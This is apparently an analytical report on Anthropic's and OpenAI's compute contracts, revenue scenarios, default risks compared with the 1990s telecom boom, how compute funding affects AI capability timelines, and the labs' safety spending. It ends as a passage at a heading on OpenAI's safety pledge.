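Part of that expense comes from cautious planning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans its capacity around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). If the percentiles are accurate, demand will exceed that plan about nine times out of ten, and the company will have to rent the extra capacity at short notice or turn customers away.

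The third route, which Anthropic calls Anthropic Direct, gives it dedicated sites that it doesn't own. Partners find the land and power and run the data centres, and Anthropic leases the equipment. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. The company can reserve buildings and power early and choose the chips later, when it knows more about demand. But *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that some of the power contracts last 20 years, four times as long as the chip leases. Anthropic could be left paying for electricity at a site whose chips it no longer wants.

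Anthropic spent only $482 million on its own property and equipment in the first half of 2026. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI more often buys chips and servers outright, which requires more money upfront.

### Anthropic's commitments

In early November Anthropic reported $895.4 billion of compute commitments and other purchase and lease obligations, and eight days later it raised the total to $900.9 billion. The table lists the largest contracts the company has described.

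| Supplier | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft has not delivered |

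Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft set minimum payments that it owes no matter how little compute it uses (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). These minimums add up to $276.2 billion, less than a third of Anthropic's total commitments. Most of the rest is for leases and for contracts with smaller suppliers, several of which have yet to secure buildings or loans. For example, $34.9 billion of the commitment to the cloud company Lambda lapses if Lambda cannot lease a site.

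The SpaceX deal is the most flexible and one of the most expensive. Once SpaceX has delivered everything, the deal will cost about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, nearly as much as Anthropic's whole compute bill at its third-quarter rate. Cape Fear Advisors expect Anthropic to drop it first if it needs to save money. But SpaceX can also end the deal on 90 days' notice, possibly before Anthropic's replacement sites are ready.

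Of the $895.4 billion, $213.8 billion depends on conditions that suppliers have yet to meet or is in contracts that one side can end. But the total excludes an estimated $150–175 billion, most of it for Google's chips, for capacity that has no fixed price and is due to arrive between 2028 and 2031.

Spread evenly over ten years, these commitments of $900.9 billion would come to $90 billion a year. If compute keeps taking 57% of revenue, Anthropic would need revenue of $158 billion a year to cover that, or 2.3 times its third-quarter rate. The actual schedule is much less even. Anthropic expects to pay $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, with nearly all of the rest due between 2031 and 2045. In the table, the $451.6 billion is assumed to include the $70.7 billion.

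| Period | Due | Per year | Revenue needed per year at 57% |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion | $124 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion | $206 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion | $53 billion |

The even spread understates payments in the years when Anthropic's revenue is hardest to predict and overstates them in the 2030s. Payments will also vary within each period. In the commitments that Anthropic breaks down by year, payments rise from $29.2 billion in 2027 to $44.4 billion in 2028.

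Revenue of $206 billion is three times the third-quarter rate and slightly more than Anthropic's forecast for 2028. That is not an extreme requirement for a company whose quarterly revenue has grown about twelvefold in a year. But 57% is only the current share, and a company whose growth had slowed could spend less of its revenue on research for future models.

### OpenAI's commitments

OpenAI hasn't published a list of its contracts, so estimates of their total value differ. Deutscher cites a July figure of more than $665 billion. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) counts $730.4 billion, including contracts that set only an upper limit. About $300 billion of this is with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. Most of the contracts have no published cancellation terms, so outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI must pay in a bad year.

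*Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts* (Scott, 2026) describes the Oracle deal as a five-year contract. The deal therefore averages $60 billion a year, 50% more than OpenAI's annualized third-quarter revenue.

If OpenAI spread the $730.4 billion evenly over ten years, it would need revenue of $128 billion a year to keep the payments at 57% of revenue, Anthropic's ratio. But much of it is probably due sooner. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) gives a similar total, $750 billion, for the years to 2030. If OpenAI has to pay the $730.4 billion by then, it will owe about $172 billion a year and need revenue of $302 billion a year at the same ratio, or 7.5 times its third-quarter rate.

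OpenAI does not expect compute to take as little as 57%. Its July presentation forecasts about $840 billion of revenue from 2026 to 2030, $856 billion of spending on compute and infrastructure, and a cash shortfall of $278 billion. The identity then gives its other costs:

other costs = 840 + 278 − 856 = $262 billion

OpenAI therefore plans to spend slightly more on compute over five years than it earns, and to pay for nearly everything else with outside money.

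The next table compares both labs' commitments with revenue on the low, middle and high paths. The commitments are average annual payments up to the end of 2030, which are $117 billion for Anthropic (from October 2027) and $172 billion for OpenAI. Each lab's revenue is its average for 2028–2030, based on its present share of the two labs' combined revenue (63% for Anthropic and 37% for OpenAI). The last row shows the low path if revenue only doubles in the first year.

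| Path | Combined revenue per year | Anthropic's commitments as a share of its revenue | OpenAI's | Both labs' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | $1,707 billion | 11% | 27% | 17% |
| Middle | $716 billion | 26% | 65% | 40% |
| Low | $486 billion | 38% | 95% | 59% |
| Low, after doubling | $279 billion | 67% | 166% | 104% |

Anthropic could meet its commitments on any of the three main paths. OpenAI could meet its commitments on the middle path, but on the low path it would have almost nothing left for staff, offices or other costs. The result for OpenAI is less reliable than the one for Anthropic, because OpenAI's contracts may run past 2030 or allow it to buy less. Both labs will probably sign more contracts if they grow, so the percentages on the high path understate what they would spend.

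### Money from other businesses

The labs' suppliers are now paying for most of the construction. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet (Google's owner) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is up to $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025.

OpenAI and Anthropic could have paid for only a small part of the four companies' capital spending. Even if all of OpenAI's costs had been for compute, the two labs would have spent on compute at an annual rate of about $123 billion in the third quarter, a sixth of the four companies' total. The comparison is loose because a company pays for a data centre at once but collects rent for years, and because some of Amazon's spending is on warehouses. The four companies cover the rest mainly from advertising, online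 shopping, software and ordinary cloud services, but they have less and less cash to spare. The Next Web reported in October that the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning that their capital spending exceeded the cash their businesses generated.

A slowdown at the labs would therefore not stop these companies from building, at least at first. They use a lot of the capacity themselves and could rent some of it to others. A slowdown would still hurt them, though. Amazon's cloud business had about $578 billion of contracted future revenue in September, and AIStockWire counts $248 billion of contracts with the two labs. If Amazon's figure includes all of those contracts, the labs account for 43% of it.

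Oracle has much less other income to fall back on. *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company raised $20 billion in shares and debt in November and then announced that it had all the money it needed for the contract. Some of the financing comes from Oracle's own suppliers. Oracle does not expect its free cash flow to turn positive until the second half of its 2028 fiscal year, so for more than a year it will be spending in advance, relying on promised payments from OpenAI, which loses money.

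### If revenue falls short

If a lab's revenue fell short of expectations, it would probably spend its cash first. Suppose Anthropic's revenue stayed at October's annual rate of $81 billion, and its costs other than compute stayed at $18.5 billion a year. It would have $62.5 billion a year for compute, or $266 billion by the end of 2030, against $452 billion of commitments over the same period. Its $250 billion of cash would cover the $186 billion gap and leave about $64 billion. Anthropic could therefore meet those commitments without any revenue growth, but it couldn't also pay for most of the Google chips that the $452 billion excludes, or for debts to suppliers that came due.

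If revenue instead halved and stayed there, the cash would run out towards the end of 2029.

OpenAI has much less room to fall short of its revenue plan. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months before, and EconoTimes reports that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections. If revenue fell 20% short of the plan for all five years and costs did not change, OpenAI would take in $168 billion less, and its need for outside money would rise 60%, from $278 billion to $446 billion.

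The next step is to sell shares, on worse terms than before. EconoTimes describes OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation as a reduced target, and Radar Digital reports that the company also cut its fundraising target to $20 billion, less than half of this year's expected cash shortfall. Anthropic has fared better with investors so far, with its shares trading above $110 on 1 December, a third more than the listing price.

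Borrowing becomes harder at the same time, because lenders look at the same revenue. Elon Musk wrote in October that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial income from sources other than AI data centres. Musk has an interest in the matter, since he runs SpaceX, which competes with such companies to rent out capacity. But Anthropic also warns in its filing that some of its suppliers depend on outside loans, and that if those loans become unavailable, it may get its capacity late, at a higher price or not at all.

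A lab that cannot raise enough money will delay spending on compute. Anthropic could leave the SpaceX deal, refuse capacity that Microsoft delivers late, and put off choosing chips for its dedicated sites. It could make deep cuts before customers noticed, because less than a third of its compute in the first half of the year went to serving them. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that if OpenAI earned only $50 billion in 2028, it might have to build more slowly. OpenAI's revenue reached an annual rate of $50 billion two years early, but by then it had also promised to spend far more.

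If a contract allows no delay, the lab can try to rent out the compute it doesn't need. It would probably get a low price, because other labs would be short of customers too. In early December The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. If rates fell to 40% below what the lab pays, it would lose $4 billion a year renting out capacity that costs it $10 billion a year.

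After that, the lab would ask its suppliers to accept lower or later payments. A supplier with an empty data centre may agree, particularly if it owns shares in the lab that a bankruptcy would wipe out. This gives labs some protection, but Google and Amazon could lose a customer, an investment and a loan at the same time. Amazon holds $6.2 billion of older loans to Anthropic and can recover some of this by withholding payments it owes the company.

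### Who would bear the loss

If a lab defaults, its shareholders lose money first. In Anthropic's case, they include the chip and cloud companies that bought $26 billion of its shares in November. Its suppliers lose next, because their contracts give them a claim on a company that cannot pay. Google, Amazon and Microsoft could survive that loss, but Oracle and the smaller cloud companies would still owe money for data centres they had built for one customer.

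Other lenders are harder to see because their loans do not appear on Anthropic's balance sheet. Forkast reports that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone have arranged $71 billion of debt through companies created to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped paying rent, the lenders would be left with used chips, and chip makers would lose orders because customers would buy fewer new chips while used ones were cheap. For roughly $30 billion of the safest debt, Broadcom has promised to cover part of any fall in the chips' resale value.

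### The telecom boom of the late 1990s

Investors have paid in advance for very fast growth before. In the five years after the United States opened its telephone markets to more competition in 1996, telecom companies invested roughly $500 billion, much of it borrowed, partly to lay fibre-optic cable for the internet. Executives at WorldCom, one of the largest, claimed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12.5× a year. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, estimated in 1998 that traffic was doubling about once a year.

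Over three years, traffic grows almost 2,000-fold at the first rate and eightfold at the second. Demand for the networks was in hypergrowth but still far too small to fill them. Better equipment also let each fibre carry much more traffic. By one widely quoted estimate, carriers were using less than 5% of the fibre by 2002, and prices had collapsed.

Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, went bankrupt in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt. ST Telemedia later bought 61.5% of it for $250 million. WorldCom went bankrupt that July with about $41 billion of debt, after an accounting fraud, and its bondholders got back around 36 cents on the dollar. Equipment makers had lent customers the money to buy their products. By 2000, Lucent had promised about $8 billion of such loans. Its annual sales fell from $38 billion in 1999 to $8.5 billion in 2003, partly because it had spun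 off some of its businesses.

Google, Amazon and Broadcom have offered Anthropic $77 billion in financing, and they run the same risk of losing both the loan and the sale. Anthropic is otherwise better placed than the telecom companies were. It has about $250 billion in cash, whereas they had mostly debt, and it has recently been paying extra to get more compute rather than leaving capacity unused. OpenAI looks more like the telecom companies because it has large losses and relies on new money.

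If the AI build-out goes wrong, it may leave behind less of value than the fibre build-out did. The fibre lasted for decades, and later owners bought it for very little and used it to carry the internet traffic that eventually came. AI chips become outdated within a few years, so a buyer who waited as long for demand to recover would be left mainly with buildings and power connections.

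## What compute funding implies for capability timelines

A shortage of money for compute delays new AI capabilities only to the extent that they depend on compute. Researchers have measured most of the growth rates that link a lab's spending to its models' capabilities, and a revenue slowdown would affect some of these rates much more than others.

### From a dollar to effective compute

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth of compute spending at 4× a year for Anthropic, which spent only $433 million in 2023, and 3× for OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue has grown even faster than its compute spending, so revenue growth could slow for a while before growth in compute spending has to slow too.

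A dollar also buys more computing each year. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of new AI chips has risen 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. The gains come in jumps. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Labs that rent chips may miss some of the benefit when capacity is scarce. In May 2026 Epoch AI noted that hourly rental prices for chips had risen about 30% that year, probably because of demand from OpenAI and Anthropic.

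The global supply of AI chips limits how much computing power the labs can buy in total. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The 2.5× estimate is consistent with the largest cloud companies' capital spending, which has been growing about 1.7× a year. That is the spending growth needed if performance per dollar improves 1.49× a year.

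Customers and research compete for a lab's compute. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and uses 30 for customers. If its total compute grows 50% to 150 units while its customers' needs double to 60, the compute left for research grows only 29%, from 70 units to 90. Running models more efficiently eases this conflict. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6×.

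Better algorithms let a lab reach the same performance with less computing. Effective compute counts this gain as if it were extra hardware, so if a lab doubles physical compute and its algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows sixfold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows about 3.5× a year. Other forecasters use figures as high as 5×, and this is one of the least certain rates in the chain.

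In the first half of 2026, at least $67 of every $100 Anthropic spent on compute went to research and development. A year later, $67 would buy chips that would have cost $100 a year earlier, and with algorithms 3.5 times as efficient, those chips could do work that would have taken $350. Effective compute can therefore grow fivefold in a year without more spending, if algorithms keep improving at the same rate.

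### The time to a tenfold increase

Benchmark scores tend to rise by similar amounts each time effective compute multiplies by the same factor. It is therefore useful to convert growth rates into the time that a tenfold increase takes. If compute grows by a factor of g each year,

years to a tenfold increase = ln 10 ÷ ln g

This gives 2.5 years if compute grows 2.5× a year and 5.7 years if it grows 1.5×.

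| Quantity | Growth per year | Years to a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4× | 1.7 |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3× | 2.1 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 5.8 |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold | 2.5× | 2.5 |
| Compute used to train the largest language models | 5× | 1.4 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3.5× | 1.8 |

Training compute has grown faster than the supply of chips because labs have used more chips for each training run and run them for longer. In 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projected that the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times the compute of the largest models of 2025. A 1,000-fold increase takes 4.3 years if compute grows 5× a year, 7.5 years at 2.5× and 17 years at 1.5×.

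The next table applies the formula to the low, middle and high revenue paths. It assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic together spend 57% of revenue on compute, Anthropic's ratio for the first nine months of 2026, and that performance per dollar keeps rising 49% a year. Under these assumptions, the factor by which their compute grows each year is 1.49 times the factor by which their revenue grows.

| Path | Compute growth, year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | First tenfold increase takes | Second takes |
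|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.5× | 2.1× | 1.6× | 1.5× | 2.2 years | 5.5 years |
| Middle | 4.5× | 2.6× | 2.0× | 1.7× | 1.9 years | 4.3 years |
| High | 4.5× | 3.6× | 3.0× | 2.6× | 1.6 years | 2.1 years |

Compute reaches ten times today's level in 2028 on all three paths, about six months later on the low path than on the high one. It reaches a hundred times today's level in mid-2030 on the high path and in 2034 on the low one. How quickly revenue growth fades therefore has little effect on the timing of capabilities that need ten times today's compute, but a large effect on the timing of those that need a hundred times.

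Outside money could delay the effect of slower revenue growth on compute purchases by a couple of years. If the labs' revenue followed the low path but they wanted to buy as much compute as on the middle path, with compute spending at 57% of revenue, they would need an extra $63 billion in 2028, $138 billion in 2029 and $191 billion in 2030. A reserve the size of Anthropic's present $250 billion would cover the first two years and about a quarter of the third. The labs have also signed contracts for much of the capacity due before 2030, so a slowdown would first reduce their orders for later years.

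### What forecasting models find when compute slows

Whitfill and colleagues predict the largest effect. They forecast the time horizon of AI agents, which is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that an agent completes with a 50% success rate. This time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

The argument has two steps. First, time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. Second, algorithms improve through experiments that need compute, and each improvement is harder to find than the last, so the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency soon becomes proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute. Slower growth in compute therefore slows the growth of both parts of effective compute, and halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizon.

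Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which has models of different sizes that share the same algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, time horizon rose with training compute in a roughly straight line, and one slope shared by both families explained 91% of the variation. But the line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider evidence from two families decisive.

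Under OpenAI's 2025 spending plans, compute growth would slow after about 2028. In the model, this slowdown delays agents from reaching a time horizon of one month until 2033, instead of 2029. If agents had to succeed 80% of the time, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown. OpenAI has since raised its spending plans, so the same calculation would probably now give shorter delays.

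OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizon grew at nearly the same rate in the data. If time horizon kept growing at the same rate as compute, in the fourth year it would double about every nine months on the high path and every 19 months on the low one.

Some evidence weighs against such a strict link. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that time horizon has recently doubled every four months, although training compute has grown at a steady rate since 2020. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested that labs got a temporary boost starting in 2024 by rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. The boost would be temporary because labs cannot expand reinforcement learning as quickly once it takes up most of their training compute.

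METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, published a model in February 2026 in which AI also speeds up research. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, by Thomas Kwa, describes the improvement of software as

S′ = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

S is the efficiency of software and S′ is how fast it improves. L is human labour, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. If AI does half the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, so each of those tasks gets twice as much labour. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute, and the higher β is, the faster new ideas become harder to find. As effective compute (C × S) grows, f rises towards 100% but never reaches it.

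Kwa's median date for 99% automation of AI research is 2032. This already assumes that compute growth slows from 2.6× a year until 2029 to 2× in 2030, and gradually less after that. The results are most sensitive to β and to how much extra effective compute it takes to automate more tasks. Kwa did not report how the date changes if compute growth slows earlier.

In the middle of Kwa's parameter ranges, AI could do about 37.5% of research tasks in January 2026, and reaching 99% takes about two million times as much effective compute. If compute grows 2.6× a year and software 5×, that takes roughly 5.7 years. If compute grows only 1.5× a year from the start, it takes roughly 7.2 years, a delay of a year and a half. The delay in Kwa's full model would be longer, because Kwa assumes compute contributes 65–88% of the research input, so slower compute growth would also slow software improvement.

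The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is more complex than Kwa's model, with 33 parameters instead of eight. It first estimates when AI will be able to do all of a lab's coding, then how quickly AI will match the best human researchers in choosing experiments, and finally how fast such AI could improve itself. The model includes compute both as an input to training and as a limit on experiments.

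The new model predicted superhuman coding at the end of 2031, about five years later than the group's earlier model. Slower expected growth in compute and staff added about one of those years, and including experimental compute added another. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) still expected slower growth in training compute and staff to slow progress, leaving aside the effect of AI speeding up research.

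The group's forecasts have since moved much earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful for coding that a lab would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it. In August, Kokotajlo put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. METR then estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the increase due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by forecasting that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress.

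If they are right, slower revenue growth would come too late to matter much, because the three revenue paths are identical until the third quarter of 2027. If Kwa's median of 2032 is closer to the truth, the labs will need several more years of growing compute, and the difference between the low and high paths could change the date considerably.

### Revenue as a way to forecast capability

Some forecasters skip compute and extrapolate revenue directly. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project calculated that frontier AI companies' revenue, then about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1× a year, would reach $100 trillion a year around the end of 2031 if that growth continued. Revenue close to the size of the world economy would suggest that AI was doing most paid work. The group called this method somewhat silly, since growth in every earlier fast-growing technology sector levelled off, but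 gave it some weight because AI could in principle do any job.

Kokotajlo also said in advance that he would expect advanced AI sooner if AI revenue grew at least fourfold in 2026, and later if it only doubled or grew less. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate grew about 4.2-fold in the first nine months of the year.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project linked revenue to automation more closely, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The leading AI company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points the index rose. The forecasters guessed how much the leading company would earn when it had an automated coder, then extended the trend to that revenue. Measuring revenue against capability instead of time lets the forecast reflect changes in compute growth or the pace of research.

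The best models have been gaining about 14 ECI points a year. If every 15 points goes with a tenfold increase in revenue, that pace corresponds to revenue growing 8.6× a year. If revenue triples, as it does in the first year of all three paths, the same formula gives a gain of seven points. In the second year of the low path, when revenue grows 39%, it gives a gain of two points.

Capability could easily keep improving faster than that while revenue growth slowed, because customers might have most of the coding help they want or competition might force prices down. Revenue could just as easily grow only because more customers adopt existing models. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its formula also leaves out how much compute labs use to serve customers and how much profit they make from serving them. Nobody knows how much revenue an automated coder would bring in.

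The group gave more weight to a method that extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that they were working twice as fast with AI, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would mean a 20-fold speed-up. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or about 21 months. This method, the revenue method and one using time horizon all gave similar dates. But the same forecasters chose the assumptions for all three and say they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their views, so the agreement is less reassuring than it seems.

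Forecasters can also extrapolate the money that labs raise. Heninger (2025), in *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, found that the total capital received by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was growing between 2.2× and 3.5× a year. At those rates it would exceed all the world's wealth by 2033, so the trend must slow unless AI creates enormous new wealth. So far it has not slowed at Anthropic, which had raised roughly $259 billion by November 2026, compared with the trend's projection of about $270 billion by July 2027. Heninger also noted that OpenAI then projected its revenue to grow only about 1.5× a year, and argued that forecasts based on past AI trends look doubtful if the spending behind those trends is about to slow.

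### The loop between revenue and compute

In the loop that You and Bye describe, better models bring in revenue that buys compute for still better models. This loop can speed up or die out, depending on how much extra compute a lab can buy with the revenue from each addition to its compute.

If the revenue from 1% more compute eventually pays for more than another 1%, growth accelerates. If it pays for less, the effect fades. For example, a lab that gets 10% more compute might earn enough to add a further 14% and then 18%, or only a further 7% and then 5%.

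The measured trends give a rough estimate of how much revenue grows with effective compute. If training compute grows 5× a year and algorithms improve 3.5×, effective compute grows 17.5×. The ECI rises 14 points over the same year, or about 11 points for each tenfold increase in effective compute. Revenue grows tenfold for every 15 points, so ten times the effective compute brings 5.6 times the revenue, or about 0.75% more revenue for each 1% more effective compute.

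If labs spend a fixed share of revenue on compute, and algorithms would have improved at the same pace anyway, the loop between compute and revenue is too weak to sustain itself. An extra 10% of compute eventually leads to about 46% more compute, then has no further effect. But if algorithms improve in proportion to compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, 1% more compute leads to about 1.3% more revenue and the loop accelerates. The same data fit both outcomes, and which one occurs depends on whether compute or something else drives better algorithms.

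Even the first figure is probably too high for the future. Revenue and capability rose together while many companies were buying AI for the first time, so the formula includes some growth from wider adoption in the effect of better models. When all labs improve together, competition also passes more of the benefit to customers. The loop weakens further if customers stop paying extra for better models, if serving those models uses up the new compute, or if chip prices rise with demand.

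A lab's growth also determines how much money it can raise, so investors amplify the loop in both directions. If growth disappoints and a lab buys less compute, it risks falling behind its rivals and losing customers to them, which would slow its growth further.

The loop from sales to compute to new models is slow. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre, which uses about as much power as a million US homes, takes 2.1 years to build. If a lab orders one because of strong sales this quarter, it will get the compute in early 2029 and have a new model some months later. Labs can get compute sooner by renting existing chips, but the supply is limited.

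### What money cannot buy quickly

OpenAI and Anthropic can increase their compute faster than the world's total grows only until they use most of it. Epoch AI estimated that they used about 15–20% of operating AI compute at the end of 2025. In its example, if the two labs start with a 20% share and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five.

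That limit matters on the high path. If the world's AI compute grows 2.5× a year, it will grow 39-fold in four years. The labs' compute grows 23-fold on the low path, 39-fold on the middle path and 126-fold on the high path. The labs could follow the middle path without increasing their share of the world's compute, but the high path would require more than three times their present share. If their share is still 20%, it would have to rise to about 65%, though their rapid growth in 2026 has probably already pushed it above 20%.

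World supply is unlikely to keep growing 2.5× a year for that long. If chips keep improving at the present rate, sustaining that growth would require spending to rise about 1.7× a year, from around $1 trillion in 2026 to $8 trillion in 2030. The 2030 figure is about 7% of today's world output and nearly three times the labs' combined revenue on the high path. Epoch AI concluded that once the labs could no longer increase their share of supply, sustaining their recent 4× growth would require spending to rise even faster, which would be feasible only if AI were already greatly speeding up the economy.

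More money also takes time to become more chips. Epoch AI found that the main limits on AI chip output in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins chips and memory into a single unit, rather than production of the processors themselves. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) reported that the industry was still not buying enough compute to meet demand, despite nearly $700 billion of planned capital spending. In June, Epoch AI relayed an estimate that token supply was growing 3–4× a year and demand about 10×. In such a shortage, extra money may mostly raise the price of compute. If revenue disappointed at a lab and its rivals, and prices fell as a result, the lab would lose less compute than the drop in its budget suggests.

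Power is the other constraint. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025), a study of 500 systems built since 2019, found that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months, while their power needs and hardware costs doubled every year. The largest sites now use close to a gigawatt, so four more doublings would take them to about 16 gigawatts. Labs can spread the work across several smaller sites, but they would still need about the same total power.

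The computing capacity of the largest sites may already be growing more slowly. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The current record holder, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If no other site passes that figure first, the doubling time will have lengthened to about 11 months.

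### Progress with less compute

Epoch AI does not expect progress to stop when compute growth slows. Labs would keep the chips they had bought, new chips would continue to improve, and researchers could still develop better models with a fixed amount of compute. If spending stayed flat, better chips would increase physical compute 1.49× a year. With algorithms still improving 3.5× a year, effective compute would grow tenfold every 1.4 years, compared with every ten months at the recent growth rate of training compute. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to compute growth, a tenfold increase would take 3.2 years.

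AI that does research could keep algorithms improving. Anthropic regularly gives its models code that trains a small AI model and asks them to make it run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Gains like these would increase effective compute without new chips, but they are probably much harder to achieve in code that engineers have spent years improving.

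Research by AI also uses compute. According to Epoch AI, the value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use has recently doubled about every month. Anthropic expects AI to keep speeding up its own development, but accepts that chip production or the electricity grid could become the main limit. AI researchers might get around a compute shortage by choosing projects that need more thought and fewer experiments, though nobody has shown how much progress this could produce.

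The AI Futures Project examined what would happen after AI had taken over all AI research if compute stopped growing. In 38% of its December 2025 simulations, better judgement about which experiments to run was enough to make progress accelerate. Under its median assumptions, each doubling of research speed took 20% longer than the last, so labs would still need more compute to keep up the pace.

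## How revenue growth and competition affect safety spending

Labs publish little about how they divide staff, money and compute between safety and capability. The most specific figure comes from Anthropic, which estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research compute from 13 to 20 July 2026.

### What labs spend on safety

The estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September. It also covers how much of the company's research is done by AI and how well people oversee AI agents. According to Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026), Anthropic chose to measure compute partly because outsiders can verify it more easily than most other research inputs.

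The 6% is a low estimate of safety's share of compute. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic left out work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the compute that runs its safety classifiers, the models that screen for dangerous uses. Anthropic also pointed out that safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model, so the 6% shows little about safety's share of staff.

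Press accounts disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. IT之家 describes it as safety's share of the compute used in AI-driven research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* describes it as AI-driven research's share of all research compute, which would make it irrelevant to safety spending.

Research took at least two thirds of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026. If that share held in the third quarter, when compute cost $9.9 billion, the 6% figure implies that safety research used about $400 million of compute, which is 2.3% of revenue and an annual rate of $1.6 billion. However, the 6% comes from a single week, which may not be typical, since a large training run would lower safety's share while it lasted.

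Revenue growth can raise the amount a lab spends on safety while lowering safety's share of total spending. If a lab's research compute doubles and safety's share of it falls from 6% to 4%, safety researchers get a third more compute. Whether the lab's models are then safer depends on how much more safety work stronger models need.

Staff are limited too. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' work each week for further checks, and that about 50 of them go to human reviewers. The company's AI led about 26% of its research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. As AI takes over more of the safety research, compute will become a better measure of safety effort.

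OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not seem to have published a comparable share. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* measures safety research indirectly, using a language model to judge from titles which of the labs' publications are about safety. According to *safety blogs*, the sample was 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from DeepMind. Such counts probably overstate safety's share of the work, because labs have commercial reasons to keep capabilities research secret.

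### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

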